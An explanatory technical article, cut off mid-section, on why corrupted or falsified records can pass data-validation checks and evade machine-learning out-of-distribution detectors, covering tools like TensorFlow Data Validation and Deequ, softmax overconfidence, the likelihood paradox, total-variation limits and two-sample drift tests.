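# Corrupted and fake inputs that pass validity checks: why machine-learning systems miss them and how they can be detected

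## What a validity check establishes and what it leaves open

Machine-learning systems learn from and act on records such as temperature readings, invoices, laboratory results and log lines. A malformed record can crash a program or spoil a model, so engineers usually use software to check incoming data before it reaches the model, a practice called data validation. The software tests whether a value is present, has the right type, lies in an allowed range, and is unique where duplicates make no sense. A record that passes has *technical validity*, which means that it meets the stated requirements of format, type, range and completeness, but it may still be false. A technically valid record whose content misleads is a *corrupted input*, whatever the cause.

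Take one record from a refrigerated store: 4.1 °C at 09:00. At least four different histories could lie behind it.

| Version | How the figure came about | Air around the goods at 09:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A sound sensor among the shelves measured it | 4.1 °C |
| Drifted | The sensor has slipped over the months and now reads 3 °C too low | 7.1 °C |
| Invented | An employee typed it in without looking at a thermometer | Unknown |
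| Badly placed | A sound sensor measured it, right beside the cooling vent | Warmer than 4.1 °C, by an unknown amount |

All four versions of the record pass these checks. In each one, the temperature is a number within the permitted range, say −5 to 15 °C, no field is empty, and no other record has the same sensor and time. Tightening the range to 2–6 °C changes nothing, and a range that excluded 4.1 °C would reject the correct record along with the others.

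A more complex rule would do no better, because a check of this sort uses only the record, and the four versions of the record are identical, character for character. The *detection rate* is the share of corrupted inputs that a check flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of sound inputs that it flags. On these four records, the two rates are either both 100% or both zero. They can differ only if the check also uses information from outside the record, such as a second thermometer's reading, the sensor's calibration history or a log of who entered the number.

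*Content trustworthiness* is the extent to which the available evidence justifies relying on a record's values for a given task. Because it depends on evidence, a record can be true without being trustworthy. For example, the employee who invented 4.1 °C may have guessed right, since the store is probably near 4 °C most mornings, but nobody would have grounds for relying on the record.

### What the tools compute

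Google's TensorFlow Data Validation and Amazon's Deequ are open-source tools that automate these checks for datasets too large to inspect by eye. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues make the case for Google's tool in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019). They argue that input errors can cancel a better algorithm's gains in speed or accuracy, so companies should treat their data as a production asset as important as the algorithm.

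The tool begins with descriptive statistics. According to TensorFlow (2018), these help developers understand their data and let the software infer a *schema*, a description of the expected fields, their types and their permitted values. Engineers can correct this draft, and the tool then compares later batches with it. This saves a great deal of labour, but the expectations come from the data. Suppose the store's sensor was already reading 3 °C low in the month that supplied the statistics. Any limit an engineer sets after looking at that month will incorporate the error, and the drifted readings will pass. A check can be no better than its *baseline*, which is the past data, or a model fitted to those data, used to judge new records.

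Deequ starts from the other end: users write down what should hold. Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018), in *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, describe these statements as "unit tests" for data, after the small automated tests that programmers write for their code. Their worked example is a video-streaming service that checks its viewing logs before storing them. The customer's identifier must not be missing, the start of a viewing must come before its end, and the priority field may hold only "hi" or "lo". Deequ turns each constraint into a metric, computes the metrics over the whole dataset and reports which constraints held. For a dataset D of N records, two of the metrics are

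Completeness = |{d ∈ D : d(col) ≠ null}| / N

Compliance = |{d ∈ D : p(d)}| / N

Completeness is the fraction of records with an entry in the column, and compliance is the fraction that satisfy a rule p. A third metric, uniqueness, is the number of values that occur exactly once divided by the number of distinct values. For a day of hourly readings from the store, N is 24. With the range rule as p, all three metrics equal 1 whether every reading is right or every reading is 3 °C too low.

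Some of Deequ's metrics summarize many records. Users can set limits on a column's mean or standard deviation, its correlation with another column, or how a metric changes over time. In the streaming example, Deequ issues a warning when the number of newly added records is more than three standard deviations from its previous mean, and an error when it is more than four. A similar rule on the mean temperature might well catch a sensor whose readings shift by 3 °C overnight, but it would be less likely to catch the same shift spread over half a year.

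Predictability, as Schelter and colleagues call it, is the metric that comes closest to testing whether a value is correct. Deequ trains a model on a sample of the records to predict one column from others, tests it on the remaining records and returns a score for the column. In the streaming example, postcode and city should predict the country of residence with 99% precision. For the store, one could try to predict the temperature from the compressor's power draw and the number of door openings. But the model learns from the recorded temperatures. If the sensor read 3 °C low throughout, the model will learn to predict low temperatures and its predictions will match the held-out readings. The score will look fine because it measures how consistent the columns are with one another.

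Schelter and colleagues distinguish *syntactic* accuracy, which compares a value with the set of permitted values, from *semantic* accuracy, which compares it with the real thing. If a product is red, "blue" in its colour field is syntactically accurate but semantically wrong, while "XL" is wrong in both senses. They define accuracy but claim direct coverage only for completeness and consistency, which are what a program can work out from a table. Deequ also lets users write their own code and call outside services. The streaming example uses this to fetch the size of the film catalogue and cap the number of distinct titles. An engineer at the store could similarly fetch a second thermometer's reading and compare it with the first. The tool would then be checking content, but only because someone had bought and installed the second thermometer.

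Both tools are still available. TensorFlow's *TFX* page, which documents the larger platform that includes Google's tool, lists Data Validation 1.21.0 alongside the platform's release 1.21.0. Google's tool seems unlikely to gain new features, because *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21* (Kuppala and Witcher, 2026) limits future work on it to security and bug fixes, dependency updates and community contributions. AWS Labs' *deequ* listing gives version 3.0.3, built for the Spark 3.5 computing engine, and still describes the tool in terms of unit tests for data.

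Much of the other research on validation concerns false alarms. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports a method that averaged 2.1 times the precision of an earlier baseline in a case study at one large technology company. Precision is the share of alarms that are justified. This gain is useful because engineers who get too many false alarms stop reading them, but precision doesn't measure how many corrupted inputs raise no alarm.

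### Four schemes for judging data

Data-quality research has long distinguished well-formed records from reliable ones, but in several ways that do not quite agree. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) sets out the classic positions. Wand and Wang define quality as how well the data in an information system match the state of the real world. Wang and Strong define it as fitness for use, and sort its dimensions into intrinsic, contextual, representational and accessibility categories. The international standard ISO/IEC 25012 instead separates characteristics inherent in the data from those that depend on the computer system holding the data. For health records that researchers reuse, Kahn and colleagues proposed a fourth scheme in 2016: conformance (the value follows the format and structure rules),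 completeness (the value is present) and plausibility (the value is believable).

The deepest disagreement is over whether to judge data by its correspondence to the world or by its fitness for use. The store's records show that data can meet either standard without meeting the other. Suppose the goods keep safely up to 8 °C. The drifted sensor shows 4.1 °C when the air is at 7.1 °C, but either figure leads to the decision to do nothing. The record fails Wand and Wang's correspondence test but, for this one decision, arguably passes Wang and Strong's fitness test. If the limit were 5 °C, relying on the same record would let the stock spoil. The badly placed sensor accurately measures the air beside the vent, so its record corresponds to something in the world, but it is no use for judging the goods on the far shelves.

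If quality depends on use, no fixed set of rules can certify a dataset for every purpose. In *An Agentic Retrieval Framework for Autonomous Context-Aware Data Quality Assessment*, Fadlallah, Mubrarak and colleagues (2026) point out that data good enough for exploratory analysis may be inadequate for a regulatory audit or safety monitoring. They built a prototype in which language models use a plain-language description of the intended use to write suitable validation rules. A separate stage checks that the rules are realistic and can run. In their tests on one dataset, the verdict changed with the intended use, as it should. This approach fits the checks to the intended use, but it adds no information about the store, so even a well-chosen rule that checks only the table can't detect an invented reading of 4.1 °C.

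A value can be plausible without matching the thing it describes, and the two properties are easy to confuse. Kahn's scheme checks plausibility as well as form, because a body temperature of 60 °C could satisfy a format rule and still be absurd. But the corrupted inputs that do the most damage tend to be highly plausible, such as a false reading of 4.1 °C in a refrigerated store.

Papers also use inconsistent names for data-quality checks. Schelter and colleagues classify a range check under consistency, while a rule about permitted values fits most naturally under conformance in Kahn's scheme, and Gopinath and colleagues have a heading called "validity / conformity". One study in their review used "timeliness" for a test of whether the data's distribution had changed, which has little to do with how recent the data are. Anyone buying or auditing a validation tool needs to know what each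 score measures and which inputs it is calculated from, because a report that a dataset is "98% accurate" could mean that 98% of its values appear on a list of permitted values.

### The evidence so far

Gopinath and colleagues reviewed research on data problems in AI systems built into physical equipment, such as vehicles, factory machinery and sensor networks. After removing duplicates, they screened 693 publications and kept 27, all published between January 2020 and February 2026. They identified 16 concerns in these studies, in two groups. Five are about *source quality*, meaning where data come from and what happened to them on the way: the identity of the source, traceability, tampering, the care taken in combining and curating data, and the condition of the sensor. The other eleven are about *content quality*, meaning whether the values, labels and coverage suit the task. They include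 missing values, noise, duplicates and outliers.

The groups overlap by design, because a source problem often shows up later as a content problem. A failing sensor, for example, is a source problem, and its wrong readings are a content problem. Content problems get more attention in the literature. Inaccurate or noisy values come up in 14 of the 27 studies, and the condition of the sensor comes up in five.

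Gopinath and colleagues' working definition of data trustworthiness is the degree to which verifiable evidence supports using the data for a particular AI task or decision. This degree varies with context and over time. For example, a calibration certificate from January is weaker evidence in October. The definition combines parts of both classic positions. It takes the focus on a particular task from fitness for use, and its requirement for verifiable evidence keeps a link with the world.

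Researchers have partly connected data problems to bad outcomes. One team in the review scores records in a food supply chain and lowers the score of any that fail a comparison across systems, but it has not validated the formula end to end. Another team added noise to data from networked sensors and found that its quality score fell as the model's prediction error rose, with a correlation of −0.95. This strong result came from a favourable test, because noise scatters the readings and a score can detect scatter in the data. A steady offset of 3 °C does not change the scatter. In a simulation of aircraft hydraulics, progressive sensor drift cut a model's recall (the share of real faults that it found) from 91.1% to 78.3%.

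For anyone building these checks, the most important finding is a pattern that the reviewers pieced together from several studies. An error at the source, before training, can become part of the training data, the model, and the baseline that the monitoring software uses. The monitor then compares new errors with old ones and does not flag them. The reviewers say that no single study has validated this chain from beginning to end, and that it can be broken, for instance by trusted reference data or redundant sensors. The chain remains a hypothesis, though the findings behind it are sound and the mechanism is convincing.

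None of the 27 studies covers the whole life of the data, from requirements and collection through training to operation. Eleven concern monitoring at run time, and only three deal with the integrity of training data or model updates. The research is therefore most concentrated at run time, when some errors can no longer be detected if the pattern above holds. One study reports telling a human operator that an input looked unfamiliar, but it did not examine how the operator interpreted the message.

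The reviewers acknowledge several limits. One of them did all the screening and coding. They devised the quality threshold themselves, though adding back the five studies that fell below it did not change the conclusions. They searched three databases for papers in English, and the studies differed too much to produce a pooled estimate. Ten of the 27 studies received a high quality rating and the rest a moderate one. The review also contains little about large language models, agents or synthetic data, and its conclusions may not apply to them.

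### Biased, falsified and sensor-corrupted data

The three bad versions of the store's record illustrate three kinds of corrupted input. Distinguishing them is useful because evidence that exposes one kind can fail to expose another.

*Sensor-corrupted data* are readings distorted by a fault, drift or outside interference in the measuring device. The drifted thermometer is an example, and its error shows up when a calibrated thermometer placed next to it reads 7.1 °C while it reads 4.1 °C. The difference between a reading and the value that a model or the other readings predict for it is the *residual*, here −3 °C. A single large residual could be an accident, but one that grows month after month points to drift. The comparison works only if the reference is accurate, and a second sensor of the same make and age may have drifted just as far.

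*Falsified data* are records that someone invented or altered on purpose. A calibrated thermometer is much less help in detecting these. If the employee guessed well, the residual is close to zero, and if not, the thermometer reveals an error but not its source. The useful evidence concerns how the record was made. For example, the thermometer's own memory may have no measurement at 09:00, the door log may show that nobody entered the store between 08:00 and 10:00, or the same run of figures may appear every week. Validation rules can even encourage falsification. An employee who forgot the morning round gets an error message for leaving the field blank but none for typing 4.1.

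A record's *provenance* is its documented origin and handling history. A digital signature can help to establish who issued a record and whether anyone has changed it since. Gopinath and colleagues stress that provenance does not by itself prove a value correct. The drifted sensor gives wrong readings even though it is a known device at a known place and nobody has altered its data.

*Biased data* are records whose values or coverage err systematically in one direction or for one group. The sensor beside the vent would pass any calibration and its records are genuine, but they always make the store look colder than the goods are. Exposing this bias requires measurements from elsewhere, for example by putting loggers among the goods for a week and comparing their readings with the fixed sensor's. Bias in coverage is even harder to see because the evidence is missing records. If the store logs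 temperatures only while staff are present, each record can be true and the log can be complete by its own rules, yet a compressor failure at night won't appear in it. A completeness check misses this gap because it counts empty fields in existing records, and no rule requires a record for those hours.

A fourth term, *out-of-distribution input*, means an input unlike the data on which a model was trained. Many monitoring methods are designed to detect such inputs, partly because neural classifiers can assign high confidence to unfamiliar data. But an input can be unfamiliar without being corrupted, or corrupted without being unfamiliar. A genuine reading of 19 °C after a power cut may be unlike anything in the training data, even though it is the reading the store needs, while the false 4.1 °C looks like thousands of earlier records.

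These kinds of bad data can overlap. A drifted sensor errs in one direction, so its readings also fit the definition of biased data. It differs from the sensor at the vent in its remedy, because recalibration corrects drift but not poor placement. Either error can also be deliberate. A manager who moves a working sensor next to the vent the day before an inspection has both biased and falsified the data. The loggers among the goods would reveal the bias, but showing that it was deliberate would take other evidence, such as a maintenance record, a photograph of the sensor's earlier position, or testimony from a colleague who saw it moved.

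## Why a trained model gives no warning

After the false reading of 4.1 °C passes its checks, it goes to a trained model, which returns a prediction and usually a confidence. A bad input can't lower the confidence for any of the four versions of the store's record, because the four records are identical and a trained model normally gives the same output for the same input. Confidence can also stay high, or even rise, when a false input looks quite unlike the true ones.

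### What a classifier estimates

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes. It learns p(y|x), the probability of an answer y given an input x. For the store, x might be the temperature and the compressor's power draw, and y either "goods safe" or "goods at risk". Training adjusts the model's parameters until it gives high probability to the recorded answer for each recorded input. Training does not reward the model for flagging a false x, and the training data do not mark which inputs are false.

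How common x is also drops out. By Bayes' rule,

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ p(x|y′) p(y′)

where the sum runs over all the classes y′ and equals p(x), the probability density of the input itself. Suppose one input is a million times rarer than another under every class. The numerator and the denominator both shrink by a factor of a million, and p(y|x) stays the same. Even a perfect estimate of p(y|x) can therefore be identical for an everyday input and a freakish one.

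A false input can support a correct answer. If the store's sensor read 3 °C low throughout the training period, while inspectors judged the goods by examining them, the model would learn what condition to expect of goods recorded at 4.1 °C. It would predict well as long as the error stayed the same. Recalibrating the sensor would correct the readings but make the predictions worse. The model's confidence reflects the link between recorded inputs and recorded answers, which can be strong even when the inputs are wrong.

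### From scores to confidence

Most neural classifiers end with one score per class, called a *logit*, which can be any number. To turn logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities, let the difference between two logits be the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

log(p_j / p_k) = f_j − f_k

This forces each p_k to equal C·exp(f_k), with the same constant C for every class. The probabilities must sum to 1, so C = 1 / Σ exp(f_r), and the result is the *softmax* function:

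p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_r)

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The pairs (2, 0) and (−98, −100) give the same probabilities, so a network can't indicate that an input fits no class by giving every class a low logit. The probabilities of the listed classes also sum to 1, which leaves none for "the sensor is broken" unless someone has made that a class.

Suppose a linear model judges whether the store's door is open or shut from a single number x, the temperature in degrees above the set point of 4 °C. The model has no bias terms (constants added to the logits). Let the logit for "open" be x and the logit for "shut" be 0. At 6 °C, x is 2, the logits are (2, 0), and the confidence in "open" is e²/(e² + 1) = 7.39/8.39, or 88%. Tripling x to 6, which corresponds to 10 °C, gives logits of (6, 0) and raises the confidence to e⁶/(e⁶ + 1) = 403.4/404.4, or 99.8%.

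The second input is a reading of 10 °C, well inside the permitted range of −5 to 15 °C. If no training reading was above 7 °C, the model has no example near it. The confidence still rose, because it depends on the input's distance from the boundary between the classes. A faulty sensor that jumps to 10 °C therefore produces a more confident "open" than a working sensor in a store whose door is open.

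### Far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of deep networks behaves in the same way as the one-line model. A ReLU is a unit that outputs max(0, t) for an input t, so it passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network reduces to a linear function plus a constant, f(x) = Vx + a. There are finitely many such patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many regions with flat sides, each with its own V and a.

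As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, it moves along a straight path through the regions. The regions are convex, so the path cannot re-enter one it has left, and there are only finitely many, so it eventually stays in one. From then on, the gap between two logits grows linearly with α, as in the door model. The softmax exponentiates this gap, so the confidence in the leading class tends to 100%.

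The theorem requires that no two classes have identical rows in V, which Hein and colleagues regard as a very weak requirement, and that the input can grow without limit. It holds for almost every x, except in directions where the leading classes tie. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, nor does it apply directly to a temperature that a range check confines to a 20-degree range. A range check can't catch the false 4.1 °C, but it does block the distant inputs that the theorem covers.

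For inputs inside the permitted range, the evidence has to come from experiments. Hein and colleagues trained networks on four image collections, fed them random noise and scaled it up until the networks' confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images. When they forced these inputs back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

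Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, doesn't help here because confidence still approaches 100% far from the training data. A radial basis function network avoids this problem because each logit is a sum of terms that shrink toward zero with distance from the training examples. Far from all of them, every logit is close to zero, so each of K classes gets a probability close to 1/K.

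Retraining partly fixes the problem. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data, searched around each one for the variant on which the network was most confident, and penalized that confidence. The table shows the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks. With ten classes, the lowest possible value is 10%.

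| Images given to the network | Ordinary training | Training with penalized noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Photographs from other classes (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.4% |

The noise row makes the method look better than it is, because the training used the same kind of noise. The drop for house numbers is more impressive, because the training included none. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10, the average did not change. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the genuine CIFAR-10 images, the retrained network also accepted 71% of the CIFAR-100 images. Retraining worked when the unfamiliar images were obviously different, but a false 4.1 °C is much closer to the genuine readings than a photograph of a bicycle is to one of a truck.

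Gopinath and colleagues cite six studies of the same weakness in embedded systems. They consider such confidence a weak reason to rely on an output unless the system can reject the input or switch to a fallback.

### Why modelling the inputs is no simple cure

Since p(y|x) doesn't include how common an input is, the natural fix is to model p(x) as well and refuse to predict when it is low. The idea goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. A *generative model* can estimate p(x) because it learns the distribution of its training inputs. Many kinds can compute, at least approximately, the density they assign to a new input, which is called the input's *likelihood*.

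Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried this on images and got the opposite of what they expected. Their main model was Glow, a *normalizing flow*, which is an invertible network that turns an input x into a point z under a simple bell-shaped distribution. Its log-likelihood is

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

where the second term accounts for how much the network stretches or squeezes space around x. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured the likelihood in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images needed 3.464 bits on average, but the house numbers of SVHN, which the model had never received, needed only 2.389. An image in either set consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap comes to about 3,300 bits per image, all in favour of the foreign ones.

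Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result, as did Glow when trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Averaging five separately trained models left the gap almost unchanged. The stretching term seemed to be the cause, so the researchers built a version of Glow in which that term is the same for every input, but the house numbers still scored better. A model trained on house numbers does not score CIFAR-10 images better than house numbers. Images of a single colour scored best, at 0.589 bits.

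A check that flags only low likelihoods will miss a sensor stuck at its average reading. Suppose the store's 24 hourly readings are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 4 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. Even a perfectly correct model of this process rates a day on which every reading is exactly 4.0 as the most likely. The log-density of that day exceeds that of a real day by 12 on average, a factor of roughly 160,000. A working sensor almost never produces such a day, but a sensor stuck at 4.0 produces one every day.

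#### The competing explanations

Nalisnick and colleagues explain their result by comparing the pixel statistics of the two image sets. The average values are similar, but the house numbers vary less, so they lie inside the region that CIFAR-10 occupies, near the peak of the density. The argument uses a second-order approximation, which they admit is crude, but they tested the argument by making images greyer, which reduces their variance, and the likelihood rose as expected.

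On the *typicality* account, the mistake is to treat a high-density input as a typical one. This account starts from the same geometry. In a space with many dimensions, hardly any genuine samples lie at the density peak, just as hardly any real days in the store have 24 identical readings. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, notes that a foreign input nearer the peak than the genuine data gets a higher likelihood.

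Information theory makes part of this exact. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on an identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. Let P be the distribution of the training data, Q that of the foreign data and M the model. The average log-likelihood of data from P under M equals −H(P) − KL(P‖M), where the entropy H measures how spread out the data are and the divergence KL measures how badly the model fits them. The same holds for Q, and subtraction gives

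average for P − average for Q = KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

If the model fits the training distribution perfectly, KL(P‖M) is zero. Foreign data still get a higher average log-likelihood than the training data whenever their entropy is lower by more than KL(Q‖M). Simple foreign data can therefore score higher than complex training data even under a perfect model.

Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding random noise to the house numbers. As the noise increased, the ranking of the two sets went from badly wrong to almost perfect. A real detector can't add noise only to the foreign inputs, so their method compares each input with stored training examples and adds more noise the less similar it is. They then replaced the inputs with pure noise of the same strength, and detection worked about as well. They conclude that entropy, more than content, governs how the model ranks inputs.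 The detection also seems to have come from the comparison with stored examples, since in this last test the flow received only noise whose strength the comparison had set.

None of this explains why such a model never generates a house number. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains it by the fact that probability is density times volume. Simple images vary in fewer independent ways, so they can occupy a region so thin that its total probability is negligible even though its density is high. In the paper's toy example, the density has two bumps, and the one for foreign inputs is thinner in one direction. If that bump holds a thousandth of the probability but is 2,000 times thinner, its peak is about twice as high as the other's. The paper's detector therefore accepts an input only if its likelihood is high and the surrounding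 region is thick enough. It equalled or beat the best published results for the same underlying models.

Kamkari and colleagues present this as a complement to another explanation, based on what the networks learn. Earlier work found that flows concentrate on local detail and correlations between neighbouring pixels, which different image sets share. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) extends the finding to a diffusion model, the type behind many current image generators. A better fit to genuine images evidently does not guarantee better detection, since the paper also reports a case in which a simple statistical model of image features steadily improved at detecting foreign images while its fit to genuine test images worsened.

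#### What later work has settled

By 2026 the failure was no longer disputed, and *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five families of proposed corrections. The contribution of entropy is also settled, because the identity above is a theorem. I think low variance, low entropy and low dimension are overlapping descriptions of the same fact, that the foreign data are simpler.

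Researchers still disagree about how much imperfect training contributes to the failures. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) cites work that rejects the typicality account and attributes them to errors in the estimated density. But Kim and Yoon cite Le Lan and Dinh, who showed in 2021 that the paradox can arise even with a perfect density estimate.

An example supports Le Lan and Dinh's argument. Suppose the sound readings from a gauge are spread evenly between 1 and 10 units, so that all have the same density. If we store the logarithm of each reading instead, a reading of 10 has ten times the density of a reading of 1. The records contain the same information, but a likelihood threshold can now reject the reading of 1 and accept the reading of 10. Estimation error may well cause many of the observed failures, but even without it, density would not measure whether a reading is sound.

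Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that likelihood is the optimal score if foreign data are uniformly distributed. In general, the best score is the ratio of an input's density under sound data to its density under foreign data. If foreign data are uniform, the second density is constant, so likelihood ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio. But house numbers are far from uniform, and so are invented temperatures, which tend to cluster around plausible values.

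### The limit for any check that uses only the record

Suppose now that the score is perfect. Let P be the distribution of sound records and Q that of corrupted ones, with densities p and q, and let A be the set of records that a check flags. The detection rate is Q(A) and the false-positive rate is P(A). Their difference is the integral of q − p over A, which is largest when A contains exactly the records for which q exceeds p. That maximum is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, so for every check

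detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q) = ½ ∫ |p − q|

The distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same record. The limit applies to simple rules and to neural networks of any size, whatever score they use, because flagging records by a network's output is also a way of choosing A.

Suppose a thermometer's readings scatter around the true temperature with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and a fault adds 0.5 °C to each. If the true mean is known, the rule that maximizes the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate flags any reading more than 0.25 °C above that mean, halfway between the sound and faulty means. It catches 59.9% of the faulty readings and wrongly flags 40.1% of the sound ones, a difference of about 20 percentage points. With n independent readings, the check can use their average, which has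 a standard deviation of 1/√n °C.

| Independent readings | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.9% | 40.1% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 78.5% | 21.5% | 0.57 |
| 25 | 89.4% | 10.6% | 0.79 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.99 |

A false-alarm rate of 40% would be too high for any store. If the operator tolerates only 1%, the best check on a single reading detects 3.4% of faulty readings, while the best check on a batch of 100 readings detects 99.6% of faulty batches.

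The good figures in the last row assume that the readings are independent and that someone knows the true mean. If every pair of readings has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same draught affects them all, 100 readings allow a difference of only about 0.28. The true mean matters because a faulty thermometer in a store at 4.0 °C produces exactly the same distribution of readings as a sound one in a store at 4.5 °C. If both situations are possible, no one can tell them apart from that thermometer's readings, however many there are.

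Falsified data can also be impossible to detect even when the true mean is known. If someone draws invented readings at random from the true distribution, P and Q are equal, so the distance between them is zero at any sample size. Every check then flags real and invented records at the same rate. An employee making up numbers probably won't manage this, since people are poor at imitating randomness, but a short program with access to past readings could come close.

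### Learning to detect without examples of corruption

The limit describes the best possible check when P and Q are known. A real detector usually has sound training data but nothing from Q, which makes its task harder. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when this task is possible in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call detection learnable for a given family of paired sound and foreign distributions if some algorithm, trained only on sound data, gets arbitrarily close to the best available rule for every pair as the training set grows.

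If the family contains all possible pairs, detection is not learnable with any non-trivial set of rules, because sound and faulty data can overlap. For example, a reading of 4.3 °C could come from a sound or a faulty thermometer. Accepting it causes the fewest errors if one record in a hundred is faulty, but rejecting it does if 99 in a hundred are. The sound training data contain no information about which case applies, so collecting more of them does not help.

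Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result that applies to many standard rule sets even when sound and foreign data never overlap. For fully connected neural networks, detection in this setting is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The store's temperatures meet that condition, since there are 201 values between −5.0 and 15.0 °C at one decimal place, but its sound and foreign data do overlap, because a reading of 4.1 °C can be true or false.

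Fang and colleagues also show when detection can be learned, provided the number of possible sound distributions is finite. The necessary and sufficient condition is, roughly, that one rule can do nearly as well as possible on the sound data and on every kind of foreign data at once. They expect this to be feasible for images that differ clearly in content and style. They advise designing different detectors for different settings rather than expecting a universal one.

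*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches more hopeful results by relaxing the definition of learnability. The relaxed version lets the amount of training data required depend on the distributions, while the stricter one requires a single bound for all of them. Even then, a lack of overlap between sound and foreign data doesn't guarantee that detection is learnable, which disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper. Detection does become learnable if a fixed minimum distance separates the two kinds of data, or if they don't overlap and the density on either side can't change too abruptly. The paper's basic procedure accepts an input only if no pair of distributions that fits the training sample allows foreign data at that point.

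Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well on benchmarks because benchmark data have such convenient properties. That seems plausible, and it is a reason to be cautious about benchmark scores. Photographs of dogs and house numbers lie far apart in a suitable representation, but a true reading of 4.1 °C and a false one are identical, so none of these positive results covers them.

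### Which failures better models or more data can remove

When a model gives no warning, the cause may be the training task, the score or the record, and each calls for different spending.

The door classifier has no class for a broken sensor because nobody trained it to recognize one. Labelled examples of faults can fix this, provided that the faults leave a trace in the input and that future faults resemble the examples. Adding more readings from working sensors, labelled "open" or "shut", won't help because they contain no examples of faults.

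Anyone can tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 images at a glance, so the images contain enough information to separate the two sets, but the likelihood score uses it poorly. Better models and scores can remove this kind of failure, as the retrained classifiers and Kamkari and colleagues' detector partly did. Research on detection methods is most promising for failures of this kind.

A single reading with a 0.5 °C error doesn't contain the information needed to reveal the error, so no model can detect it. More readings help only if their expected average is known, and even then, comparing averages can't detect fake readings that perfectly imitate real ones.

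An engineer can partly test which situation applies by collecting records known to be sound or corrupted, training a classifier to separate them, and measuring its detection rate minus its false-positive rate on fresh records. Apart from sampling error, the total variation distance between the two distributions must be at least as large as this difference. A large difference therefore proves that the records contain distinguishing information that the existing model or score fails to use. If the difference is small, the result is ambiguous because the classifier may be weak.

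When the record lacks the information needed to detect an error, the remedy is to add a measurement. For example, a second thermometer, equally noisy but without the 0.5 °C error, can be placed next to the first. Subtracting one reading from the other cancels out the true temperature, so it doesn't need to be known. If the two thermometers' random errors are independent, 100 pairs of readings allow a detection rate 0.92 above the false-positive rate. With the true mean unknown, 100 readings from the first thermometer alone can't guarantee a detection rate any higher than the false-positive rate.

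## Checking incoming records against past data

A store can check a thermometer's new readings against months of old ones without buying a second thermometer. Comparing new records with a baseline of past data is usually the cheapest way to check them against information they don't contain. The problems this can catch depend on whether the comparison covers single records or batches, whether it uses raw inputs or model outputs, and whether the baseline stays fixed or is updated over time.

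A check on a single record can stop a bad one before the model uses it. A batch check is slower, since 100 hourly readings take just over four days to collect, and it can't identify which records are bad. But it can find a 0.5 °C fault that hardly shows in one reading. Batch checks therefore work well for detecting a drifting sensor, which makes every reading slightly wrong. They are much less useful for catching an employee who occasionally invents a figure, because a few false records barely change the batch as a whole.

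### Comparing two batches

A *two-sample test* measures how much two sets of records differ and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. That frequency is the *p-value*. The test raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a chosen level, often 5%.

For a single column of numbers, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. Let F(z) be the share of readings at or below z. The test statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

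Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

For the thermometer whose readings scatter by 1 °C and whose fault adds 0.5 °C, the largest gap between the true curves is 0.20, which is also the total-variation limit for one reading. With 100 old and 100 new readings, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.19 one time in twenty, so the fault's gap is barely above that threshold. With 500 of each, the threshold falls to about 0.09 and the fault is hard to miss.

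A table with several columns needs one KS test per column, and more tests mean more false alarms. The *Bonferroni correction* compensates by dividing the 5% level by the number of columns. But tests on separate columns miss changes in how the columns relate. Suppose someone fakes temperature readings by drawing at random from last year's. The temperature column and the compressor's power draw both keep their usual distributions, but warm readings no longer tend to coincide with high power draw.

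*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole records, so it can respond to such a change. It needs a measure of similarity between records a and b, such as

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

which is 1 for identical records and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The squared discrepancy is then

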